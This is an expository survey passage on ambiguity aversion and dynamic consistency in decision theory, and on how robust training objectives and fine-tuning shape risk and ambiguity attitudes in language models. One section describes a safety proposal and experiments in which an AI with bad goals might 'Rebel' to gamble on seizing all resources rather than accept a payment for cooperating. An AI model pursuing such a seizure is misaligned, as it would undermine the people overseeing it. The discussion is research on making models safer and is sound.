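In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of the same paper, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) work through the examples with numbers. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A bettor can win 10 by betting on one colour or on a pair of colours. She uses the maxmin rule and allows for any split of the 80 balls. The table gives the worst-case value of each bet, first before the draw and then after she learns that the ball is not yellow.

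| Bet | Value before the draw | Value once yellow is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

For the last column, she applies Bayes' rule to every possible composition of the urn. If the urn has no red balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be black. If it has 80 red balls, a ball that isn't yellow is black with probability one third. Given that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is therefore between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds.

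Before the draw, she prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefers a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. These are Ellsberg's choices for this urn, and they violate the sure-thing principle because the two bets in each comparison pay the same amount if the ball is yellow. Adding yellow to a bet on red removes the ambiguity, since the two colours together always make up 80 balls. Learning that the ball isn't yellow brings the ambiguity back, so she now prefers black in both comparisons. This reverses her second preference and makes her choices inconsistent over time.

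### A sunk cost, a wasted fee and a refused message

Suppose the bettor will choose between black and red, and yellow pays nothing. Before the draw she can pay S to add a prize of 10 for yellow. She then learns whether the ball is yellow, and picks black or red if it isn't. Assume for now that she always carries out the plan that looked best at the start.

If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 10/3. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − S. She therefore pays whenever S is below 10/3. At a cost of 3, paying and betting on red is worth 11/3, while paying and betting on black is worth 1/3. So she pays, and bets on red when she hears that the ball isn't yellow. At a cost of 4 she doesn't pay, and after the same news she bets on black. Her remaining choice is the same in both cases, except that in the first she has already spent 3, a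 sunk cost of the kind economics students learn to ignore.

Now suppose she can't hold herself to a plan and doesn't realize it. She can have the bet on black or yellow for free, or she can pay a fee of 0.1, learn whether the ball is yellow, and then choose between red and black, with yellow still paying 10. She pays the fee because she plans to choose red, which is worth 6.57. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, red is worth −0.1 and black 3.23, so she switches to black. Whatever colour comes up, she ends up 0.1 worse off than if she had taken the free bet.

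If she does foresee the switch, she avoids the fee but also turns down information. Without being told anything about the ball, she chooses red or yellow, worth 6.67, over black or yellow. If someone first tells her whether the ball is yellow, she will end up with black or yellow, worth 3.33, so she would pay up to 3.33 not to be told.

A bettor with a single prior has none of these problems, because Bayes' rule guarantees that her best choice after the news is the one she would have planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a bettor with a set of priors must either update only on facts and risk reversing her plans, or stick to her plans and have beliefs that depend on a prize she can no longer win.

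### The replies

The journal *Economics and Philosophy* published four replies in the same issue. The arithmetic was not in dispute. In the reply that deals most directly with the examples, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, lists three things that a theorist might want:

- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity
- consequentialism, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen
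- dynamic consistency, which means that people carry out the plans they made at the start

No theory can fully satisfy all three. The bettor with the sunk cost gives up consequentialism, and the other two bettors give up dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi agrees that wasting the fee is irrational, but he defends the bettor who refuses the message. In his view, she gives up information so that she can keep to her plan, not because she dislikes information. If she could bind herself to a plan, the message could never hurt her because she could ignore it.

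He also changes the example so that the information is useful. Without news, the bettor must choose between a bet on black or yellow, worth 3.33, and a bet on red alone, worth 0. With news, she can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise. If she can commit to that plan, the news raises her value to 6.67. If she can't, she will bet on black whenever the ball isn't yellow, and her value stays at 3.33, so she gains nothing from the news.

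Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They write that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a craving that reasoning can't remove, whereas a person can revise a decision rule they made up. Siniscalchi answers that a person may have thought it all through and still have these preferences, in which case the objection only reflects the critics' taste. That seems too generous to the bettor, because someone whose rule makes them pay to avoid a relevant fact has at least some reason to reconsider the rule.

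It is less obvious what she should use instead. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) discuss this in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, using the example of a health official who must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents some deaths and may cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official could satisfy every axiom by picking a probability and acting as if it were known. Gilboa and his coauthors think it would be more rational to admit ignorance and either fall back on a default or use a worst-case rule. Even with plenty of data, the probability can remain unclear. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the same 70-year-old smoker's details into five online calculators and got ten-year risks of heart disease from 25 to 53 per cent.

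In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that economists haven't shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. He argues that a rational person aims for robustness instead, and that a robust choice depends on which options are available. His example is a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth −10 if a god exists and 0 otherwise. A religious life is worth 9 if its god exists and −1 if none does. If only one religion is available, someone who can't rule out a 10 per cent chance that its god exists might reasonably choose the religious life.

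If there are m rival religions with equally weak evidence, following the wrong one is worth −11. Choosing among them at random then gives an average of −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 religions, this is below −10, so the secular life is better whether or not a god exists. Adding religions has therefore changed the choice from religious to secular. Standard consistency conditions rule out such a switch, but it looks sensible here. Worst-case regret, which Wang and colleagues used for reward models, also depends on the available options, because it compares each policy with the best alternative. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave regret rules out of their critique.

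The remaining reply, by Sujoy Mukerji, defended the use of ambiguity models in economics. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, conceded to Gilboa and colleagues that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This is a large concession, but the lack of a good theory of priors doesn't make it more sensible to pay to avoid facts.

### Is anyone rigging the urn?

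Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain Ellsberg's choices without revising the standard theory. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry this habit over to laboratory urns that nobody has rigged. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't were averse to it. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many people in so many countries misapply the same habit, and he notes that some newer experiments try to control for it.

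If the explanation is right, it supports robust training only in some cases. People who try to break a model search for prompts that it handles badly, so they do choose the odds. Reinforcement learning also selects for answers that the reward model overrates, even though nobody intends it to. But no opponent chooses the sampling error in a set of ordinary comparisons. This extension to training is an inference, since the critics were writing about people.

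### Repairing the set of beliefs

Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed in *Recursive multiple-priors* that the maxmin rule keeps both consequentialism and dynamic consistency exactly when the bettor updates every prior by Bayes' rule and her set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the news from one prior with the probabilities given that news from another always produces a prior already in the set.

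The set for the urn fails this test. Under one prior, all 80 unknown balls are yellow, so the chance of "not yellow" is one third. Under another, all 80 are red, so a ball that isn't yellow is black with probability one third. Multiplying these two probabilities gives black a probability of 1/9, although a third of the balls are known to be black.

In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) repair such a set by expanding it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the urn, the enlarged set allows the chance of black to be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. The worst-case value of a bet on red or yellow falls from 6.67 to 0, while that of a bet on black or yellow stays at 3.33. The bettor becomes consistent and stops making Ellsberg's second choice, but she has to ignore the one thing she knew about the urn.

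The repair also depends on which news she expects. If she expects instead to learn whether the ball is black, the original set is already rectangular and her plans never reverse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for convenient kinds of news. Epstein and Schneider allow that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Their approach is most natural when doubts about each step are separate, because a modeller can then choose any set of probabilities for each step and build a rectangular set from them. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a similar condition for a rule that doesn't use a strict minimum.

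Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead have the bettor discard any priors that would make her abandon her plan. If she has paid the sunk cost of 3, she discards every composition with fewer than 20 red balls. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red lies between one third and two thirds, so red and black have the same worst case and she can bet on red as planned. If she hasn't paid, she discards nothing.

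Her beliefs about the urn therefore depend on what she bought as well as on what she learned. Siniscalchi considers this coherent but doesn't like it. In his example, the bettor is left with exactly even odds if yellow would have paid a prize, and with a range of odds if it wouldn't have. So whether she faces any ambiguity depends on a prize she can no longer win, although ambiguity is supposed to come from a lack of information.

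### Repairing the penalty

Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors avoid the problem by evaluating plans recursively, one step at a time. If all the payoff comes at the end, the value of a plan at time t under multiplier preferences is

V(t) = −θ · log E[exp(−V(t+1)/θ)]

with the expectation taken under the nominal distribution, given what the decision maker knows at time t. Write out V(t+1) in the same way, and its logarithm cancels against the exponential, leaving −θ · log E[exp(−u/θ)]. This is what she would get by evaluating the whole plan at once. Her plans therefore never reverse, and she updates the nominal distribution by Bayes' rule like anyone else.

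When payoffs arrive in every period and she discounts the future by δ, the recursion becomes

V(t) = u(t) − δ · θ · log E[exp(−V(t+1)/θ)]

δ discounts the adversary's penalty along with the payoffs. Otherwise, a penalty fixed today would be large compared with the discounted payoffs of the distant future, so the agent would plan to be less doubtful later. If she made a new plan each year with the same θ, she would find every old plan too bold. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, formulate preferences for such settings that include both ambiguity about models and the fear that the models are wrong.

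Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) prove in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that, under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes, a decision maker with recursive preferences must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how averse she is to ambiguity. Multiplier preferences already have this property, but the result rules out a decision maker who becomes less averse to ambiguity as she becomes better off.

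A KL ball over a whole sequence of events is not rectangular. One adversary in the ball can use all η nats on the first step, and another can use all η on the second. A rectangular set would also have to contain an adversary that does both, at a total of 2η, which is outside the ball. One fix is to give the adversary a new limit at every step, which makes the set larger. Another is to track how much of the limit the adversary had reserved for the events that happened. The agent then keeps to its original plan, but its beliefs depend on more than the facts, as with Hanany and Klibanoff's rule.

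### Which training objectives are exposed?

The three-state example from the comparison of the two criteria shows why the critique applies to the KL ball. The decision maker's choice between f and g reversed when their shared payment in state C changed. If she learns that C hasn't happened, the two problems become identical, so whatever she chooses goes against one of her two plans. Training for the worst-off group is open to the same critique because it applies the maxmin rule to mixtures of groups.

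Multiplier objectives with a fixed θ avoid the inconsistency if all the uncertainty is subjective, because they satisfy the sure-thing principle by Strzalecki's theorem, but not if the decision maker treats some odds as known. For example, a bettor who accepts that exactly a third of the balls are black, and applies θ only to the unknown split between red and yellow, still makes Ellsberg's choices. Training objectives such as KLDPO don't separate known odds from doubtful ones, so they avoid the inconsistency.

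The ordinary KL penalty is also safe, even though it has an exact worst-case reading. Suppose the model has written the first half of an answer. The best policy for the rest is

π(rest | first half) ∝ π₀(rest | first half) · exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for the complete answer. The same formula solves the problem if training starts again from that point with the same β, so a policy that re-solved its problem after every word would have no reason to change course.

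### A trained policy has already made its plan

Even under an exposed objective, a trained model is in a different position from the bettor. For example, a coding agent might have to repair a crashed server with time to apply only one patch. A third of such crashes come from memory faults, and the rest from disk or network faults in an unknown ratio. Patch M fixes memory and network faults, and patch D fixes disk and network faults. The agent can read a log, without penalty, that shows whether the network caused the crash.

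This example has the same structure as the urn, with memory in place of black, disk in place of red and network in place of yellow. Before reading the log, the agent can be sure that patch D works two thirds of the time, while patch M might work only one third of the time. If the log rules out the network, patch M still works at least a third of the time, but patch D might never work. An agent that applied the maxmin rule afresh at each step would plan to use D, then switch to M if the log ruled out the network. If it foresaw the switch, it would choose not to read the log.

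Training compares whole policies instead. One candidate is "read the log, then apply D if the network is fine". Under the worst split of disk and network faults, it succeeds two thirds of the time, which no other policy beats. Training makes those actions more likely, so when the trained model reads the log in a real task and finds that the network is fine, it applies D. It doesn't solve the problem again at that point, so it doesn't reverse the plan and has no reason to avoid the log. Fixed weights give the model a way to commit to a plan, which Siniscalchi's bettor lacked.

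The sunk-cost result still holds in a weaker form. If neither patch could fix network faults, worst-case training would favour M, because D might never work. Two models trained in these two settings would then act differently after ruling out the network, even though they had the same options left. Neither model would contradict itself, so an observer would have to compare them to see anything odd. This reasoning applies to ideal policies, whereas a real model uses the same weights for both settings and may never learn to tell them apart.

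### When training recomputes the worst case

The developer's side of the process is less uniform, because training can solve for a new worst case in every small batch of data, as Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) do in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*. They start with a method that rewards each token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing the probability a DPO-trained model gives it with the probability the reference policy gives it. An adversary then reweights the answers in the batch within a KL ball of fixed radius. The weights are again proportional to exp(loss/θ), but the algorithm finds a new θ for each batch so that the reweighted distribution lies exactly on the edge of the ball.

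If the losses in a batch are roughly normal, θ is their standard deviation divided by √(2 · radius). At the radius of 0.01 used in the main experiments, θ is about seven standard deviations. If two answers have losses of 1.0 and 0.5, the adversary gives the worse one 15 per cent more weight in a batch with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 4 per cent more in a batch with a standard deviation of 2. The other answers in the batch therefore affect the relative weight of these two, much as the payment in state C affected the ranking of f and g. KLDPO uses the same θ for every batch, so the ratio between the two weights would not change.

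This doesn't make training incoherent. If the developer draws batches at random from fixed data, the average of the batch worst cases is a fixed objective, though it differs from the worst case over the whole dataset. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy generates the answers, so the nominal distribution changes with the policy, and one update could undo another. The training curves show no obvious sign of this, and the KL version's reward rose throughout training, but Jin and colleagues didn't test for it.

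The method's adversary doesn't act on individual tokens, despite the method's name. An adversary with a new allowance for every token would form a rectangular set and so avoid reversals, but it would be much more powerful. With 0.01 nats for each of 500 tokens, it could use 5 nats on one answer. By the approximation used for calibration, a statistician who saw one such answer would confuse the two distributions only about 6 per cent of the time. Token-level consistency therefore tends to require either a tiny allowance per token or an implausible worst case.

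Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the KL version of their method scored 78.5 per cent, and the same method without an adversary scored 73.2. On a German translation, the scores were 66.0 with the adversary and 60.8 without it. When they trained both versions on GSM8K's own training problems, the adversary made almost no difference (80.1 and 80.2).

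Jin and colleagues varied the radius, which sets the amount of doubt, from 0.001 to 0.5, and the GSM8K score stayed between 78.3 and 78.5. At the smallest radius, an answer whose loss is one standard deviation above average gets only about 5 per cent more weight than an average answer, so the adversary has almost no effect. Yet nearly all of the five-point gain remained, so something other than protection against a worst case may have produced it. Jin and colleagues describe their models as more consistent, meaning that accuracy holds up when the wording or language of a problem changes, not that the models keep to their plans.

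Reversals seem more likely between training rounds, when a developer collects new comparisons and recalibrates. Like the bettor, the developer might then pay to undo an earlier choice. For example, the first round might train a model to apply patch D. If new data then rule out network faults and the new worst case favours patch M, the developer pays for a second round to undo the first. A developer who foresaw this might decide not to collect the data. Choosing a policy in advance for each possible result would avoid the problem, and so would keeping θ fixed, but calibration by detection-error probabilities requires a new θ whenever the data change.

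### When a model reasons by a worst-case rule

Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, which could give them the same problem as the bettor. If an agent reasons at each step about which patch has the better worst case, its weights contain a rule that it reapplies whenever new facts arrive, rather than a fixed plan for the server. It could then read the log and switch from D to M, or give something up to avoid reading the log.

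Robust training gives a model no particular incentive to reason like this. The objectives score answers rather than the reasoning that produced them, and the best policy under a worst-case objective would apply D after reading the log. A model could more easily pick up the habit from human writing, which is full of advice to plan for the worst. Both points are inferences. Xu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all scored completed answers, and those scores can't show whether a model changed its plan.

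The server task would make a reasonable test. An experimenter could ask an agent to commit in advance to a patch for each possible log result, then let the same agent work through the task step by step. Choosing D in advance and M after the log would be a reversal, and giving something up to skip the log would count as refusing information. The experimenter should also run a version in which the agent is told that disk and network faults are equally likely. The two patches are then equally good both before and after the log rules out the network, so if the agent still switched from D to M just as often, ambiguity would not be the cause.

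## Does a model take on the attitude built into its training?

Training often changes behaviour that nobody set out to change, and it could make a model averse to risk or ambiguity in two ways. The objective can change which answers earn a high reward, as KLDPO and pessimistic reward models do, or the model can learn to turn down gambles from training examples of an agent doing so. Experiments at least partly support learning from examples, but there is much less evidence for an effect of the objective.

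### A cautious objective and a bolder adviser

The adversary in a robust training objective varies what the trainer is uncertain about, such as what users prefer or which reward model is right. The model's own decisions involve other uncertainties, such as whether a patch will fix a server, and doubt about the trainer's questions doesn't automatically become doubt about these.

Suppose users ask whether to take a sure $40 or a coin flip for $100, and 80 per cent of the people who compare answers prefer the advice to take the sure amount. The reference policy gives each piece of advice half the time, and β is 1. Plain DPO trains the model to recommend the sure amount 80 per cent of the time, but KLDPO with θ = 1 reduces this to 67 per cent. The ambiguity-averse objective produces the less cautious model here because it allows for error in the preference data, which favour caution. If the same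 majority had preferred the coin flip, KLDPO would have produced the more cautious model.

Likewise, an objective that averages rewards can produce a very risk-averse model if people reward risk-averse answers. The objective's attitude is a poor guide to the model's unless the adversary interferes with the outcomes of the model's own choices.

### Rigging the urn during training

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tried that kind of interference in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. They used meta-learning, training small neural networks with memory (not language models) on many short tasks. This method ordinarily produces agents that maximize expected reward and treat ambiguity like any other uncertainty.

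In the main task, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles. A green marble gave a reward of 1, a red one gave -1 and a white one gave 0. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other held a visible mixture. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the mixed urn whenever that urn holds more green marbles than red.

To make the agents risk-averse, the researchers changed what happened after each choice in training. The environment drew an outcome o with probability proportional to

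T(o) · exp(−V(o)/θ)

where T(o) is the outcome's true chance and V(o) is the agent's current estimate of its value. This is exponential tilting again, applied this time to the agent's experience. If the tilt were exact, an agent with θ = 1 would choose the mixture only when green marbles outnumbered red ones by more than 7.4 to 1. The experiment used an approximation based on a few sampled outcomes, and the trained agents did choose the white urn most of the time. Reversing the sign of the tilt made them seek risk. Without any tilt they were close to neutral, though not exactly.

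The agents could see what was in the urns, but every mixed urn they had drawn from before the tests was rigged against them. They were still wary during the tests, much as people in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account bring wariness from past experience to Ellsberg's urns. The agents are pessimistic by the definitions used here, because they act as if their odds were worse than the visible marbles imply.

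Grau-Moya and colleagues used a different method for ambiguity aversion. They first trained an ensemble of 20 agents on green, red and white marbles. The agents agreed about those colours but disagreed about colours they had never seen. The researchers then trained another network, which received only the mean and spread of the ensemble's value estimates and had to learn how to interpret the disagreement. For this stage they added blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble. In the tests they replaced blue with yellow, which was new to every network.

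As the mixed urn's share of yellow marbles rose, agents avoided it more if blue marbles had carried a penalty of 1 in training, and favoured it more if blue marbles had earned a high reward. A version in a small grid world gave similar results with grey marbles. Agents penalised for blue marbles picked up fewer grey ones, and also slightly fewer of the familiar, valuable green ones, because they had to steer around the grey.

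The second method trained the final network to maximize ordinary expected reward and didn't use a worst case at any stage. The network became ambiguity-averse because unfamiliar things had brought low rewards. However, the yellow marbles had an unknown payoff, whereas Ellsberg's urn has known payoffs and unknown odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that the same reasoning covers unknown odds, but they tested it only with unfamiliar marbles.

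This suggests how a pessimistic reward model might make a language model averse to ambiguity. The policy can't detect disagreement among the reward models from a single low effective reward. But if they disagree mostly on unfamiliar topics, and the language model has some internal sign that a topic is unfamiliar, it could learn over many examples that such topics tend to bring low rewards and avoid committing itself on them. This seems the most plausible link between a pessimistic objective and an averse model, though it is an inference from small agents in a task with marbles.

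### Training on the worst-scoring prompts

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model by replacing the average reward in RLHF with conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over only the worst-scoring share of results. This is also a maxmin rule, because the average over the worst tenth of results equals the lowest average an adversary could produce by making any result up to ten times as likely.

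Training only on failures would give the model few good answers to learn from. The researchers therefore started from a model fine-tuned on positive text and used every result in the early rounds, then gradually reduced each batch to its worst results. They kept the usual KL penalty throughout.

GPT-2 and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone and the openings of online comments without toxicity. Separate classifiers scored the results. With GPT-2, the risk-averse method beat ordinary RLHF overall, and most clearly on the most negative or toxic openings. One toxic opening scored −3.60 on its own, −3.47 with ordinary RLHF's continuation, and +0.49 with the risk-averse model's.

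The method reduced toxicity without lowering the average score, so the result isn't caution as defined here, which would require giving up some of that average. Ordinary RLHF had probably left a lot of room for improvement on the hardest prompts, and the method used that room by concentrating on them.

A classifier's score is not the same as quality, though. One review opening calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This raised the sentiment score from −2.99 to +0.69 and made nonsense of the review. (Ordinary RLHF's continuation, at −1.50, made little sense either, which is unsurprising for GPT-2.)

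The model never had to choose between a safe option and a gamble in any of these tasks. "Risk" in the objective means the risk of a bad score, so a model that has learned to finish rude comments politely may gamble as freely as before. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single policy that takes the level of risk aversion as an input, which would make it easier to check whether the training affects gambling. An experimenter could raise that level and see whether the same model starts turning down bets.

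### From $100 to astronomical stakes

The best evidence that a language model can acquire an averse attitude comes from training models on averse choices. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a safety proposal from Thornley and MacAskill. An AI with bad goals that maximizes its expected resources might prefer a small chance of seizing everything to a reliable payment. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would take the payment, so people could afford to buy its cooperation. But developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the proposal works only if the caution carries over to enormous ones.

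The target was an agent with utility −exp(−x/100) for x dollars, the same curve that makes multiplier preferences resemble risk aversion, with θ set to $100. To this agent, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, and a coin flip for any prize, even the whole world economy, is worth at most about $69. This extreme aversion is intended because it makes the agent's cooperation cheap to buy, though economists usually treat such implications as an embarrassment. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) restates Matthew Rabin's argument from 2000 that, under expected utility, modest aversion to small gambles implies absurd aversion to large ones.

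The training gambles had prizes of up to $100. The hardest test questions offered sums so large that the prompt told the model to treat them as representing resources, because models otherwise point out that the figures make no sense. Each question had a "Cooperate" option, with a higher chance of a moderate payoff, and a "Rebel" option, with a lower chance of a far larger one. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, chose "Cooperate" at those stakes.

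| Method | What it involves | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating 1,000 worked answers that follow the target utility | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but with 300 questions where the best options tie exactly | 70% |
| DPO | 600 pairs that prefer the target's answer to the one with the highest expected value | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

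Zhang and colleagues report that the learned aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. They found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta, with no significant loss on a test of general knowledge. A reward model trained on the same kind of data scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 per cent of the time, although judging an answer is easier than producing one.

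The aversion also partly transferred to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Some of this transfer may be unwelcome. If a developer trains an assistant to be cautious with its own money and it becomes cautious with a user's money too, it will serve a user who wants the highest expected return badly.

Even the best models rebelled about a third of the time, so Zhang and colleagues don't consider the method a reliable failsafe. For the question of robust objectives, the training methods matter more than the exact rates, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO both minimize an average loss, with no adversary. The models became risk-averse because their training examples were. The experiment doesn't show whether a worst-case objective would also make a model risk-averse. It also concerned risk rather than ambiguity, since the questions stated the odds.

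### A preference, or a habit with menus?

One question from this benchmark shows how a model could give the right answer without having the intended preference. An AI with $70,000 in the bank can take an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. In either case, it otherwise loses the $70,000. For the target agent, losing $70,000 is so bad that the gains hardly affect its ranking of the options, so it picks the one with the smaller chance of loss. A model can reach the same answer just by comparing the chances of loss, 14 per cent and 22 per cent. The benchmark includes separate questions where the riskier option is right, to detect models that have only learned to play safe.

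In one test, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) changed the format more drastically, removing the list of options and asking the model to divide a budget freely. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, tie training or DPO often answered in their training template and put the entire budget on the gamble. Training on choices between listed options had not taught them a general reluctance to take risks.

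Their own method starts from a written description of the desired character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The teacher is a copy of the model that can see this description. The student, which can't see it, answers open-ended questions about money, computing, charity and other topics, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would give to each word. None of these questions has the benchmark's format of two options with numerical odds.

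On two Qwen models, the best student chose the target's option in 90 and 95 per cent of the reformatted risk questions, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the models trained on the benchmark. The students' figures are somewhat inflated, since each is the best result from several character descriptions. On two of Google's Gemma models, the benchmark-trained models matched or beat the best student. The largest Gemma student was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

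Describing a character ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than giving instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. A broad description may also have broader effects. On all four models, the training increased a stated preference for immediate over later reward, even though nobody had asked for that change.

These results make it harder to infer a general attitude from a few bets. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' risk attitudes were also inconsistent across financial stakes. A developer who tests a model with $1,000 at stake may therefore learn little about how it would handle someone's retirement savings.

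### Can lessons in ethics make a model risk-averse?

Alignment training usually includes little about gambling, but it could still change how a model gambles. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models standard economic tests of risk attitude, repeating each test 100 times. Models with better safety ratings tended to be more risk-averse, but the link was weak. On the two tests whose figures are highlighted in the paper, safety rank explained only 8 or 9 per cent of the variation.

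They then fine-tuned five models on 178 questions with harmless, helpful or honest answers, and repeated the tests. The effect was largest on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had the least safety training beforehand.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Dollars bet out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
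| Share in stocks rather than bonds, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10 per cent rise in ethics scores went with a fall of 2 to 8 per cent in risk-taking. That is a small sample, however many times each model answered. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90 per cent on all three kinds of ethics question, hardly changed on either measure.

The wording of the betting question is also ambiguous. It offers a 33 per cent chance "to win two and a half times the amount you bet", and a 67 per cent chance of losing the bet. If the winner also keeps the original bet, the average gain is 15.5 cents per dollar bet, and refusing is cautious. If two and a half times the bet is the total payout, the average loss is 17.5 cents per dollar, and refusing is correct. Part of the change could therefore come from a different reading of the question.

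Ouyang and colleagues interpret the change as a lasting aversion to risk because instructions failed to reverse it. When told to be risk-loving, the original Mistral bet $8.16 out of $10 and the fully fine-tuned version bet nothing. But the fully fine-tuned version also bet nothing when told to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, so it may have stopped responding to the instruction. The version trained only on harmlessness responded more strongly than the original, betting $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse. A score for the sentiment of Mistral's answers also fell from 70 to 17 per cent, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than its attitude to risk. Testing a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated text would help separate the effect of training on ethics from that of narrow fine-tuning.

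The same models also read earnings calls from large US companies and predicted whether each company would invest more or less. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast was 0.124 for the original Mistral and 0.001 for the fully fine-tuned version. The paper describes this as excessive caution, but a pessimistic forecaster would predict cuts and score below zero. Because "no change" and "no information is provided" both score zero, the fine-tuned model may have mostly given those two answers, which would be evasion. Increases and decreases that cancel out would produce the same average.

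A comparison of models before and after their developers' own post-training shows a much smaller effect. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used a 13-question scale from personal finance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. They wrote five versions of each type of prompt to average out the effect of wording.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt to be aggressive | Prompt to be cautious |
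|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a neutral prompt, post-training lowered the scores by two to four points, and all four stayed in the scale's "average" band. Changing the prompt moved the post-trained models' scores by 27 to 29 points. These developers' training mostly made the models better at adopting whatever attitude was requested in the prompt, whereas full fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Mistral. Post-training may make a model slightly more risk-averse, but an unreported line in a prompt could easily hide or mimic the effect.

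The same study also tested whether the models had a stable risk attitude. It fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between two lotteries, then tried to predict further choices. The best function predicted 94 per cent of choices for the post-trained Llama and 70 per cent for the original. For a reasoning model built on Llama, it predicted only 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so calling that model risk-averse or risk-loving would mean very little.

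### Ellsberg's urns for a language model

All these experiments on language models measured attitudes to risk. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also tested ambiguity. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a choice between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds, and varied the prize. Although they tried to keep the wording neutral, the model strongly preferred the known odds, and they describe its ambiguity aversion as nearly complete.

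The same model was close to neutral about risk. When the odds were known, it switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It valued money nearly in proportion to the amount and showed little loss aversion. A penalty on all uncertain outcomes would also have made it avoid gambles with known odds, so risk aversion can't explain why it avoided gambles with unknown odds.

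Choosing the known odds isn't clearly a sign of caution either. The two bets had the same expected value if the unknown mix was as likely to favour the bettor as not, so the model gave up nothing by preferring the known one. A model that picks known odds only to break a tie would make the same choice as one that would give up a lot of expected winnings to avoid ambiguity. Lowering the known chance from 50 to 45 per cent, and then further, would distinguish the two. Letting the model bet on either colour, as Ellsberg did, would help check whether it simply believes that the unknown urn holds few winning balls. Since Ellsberg's problem is famous, the model may also be repeating the answer that people usually give.

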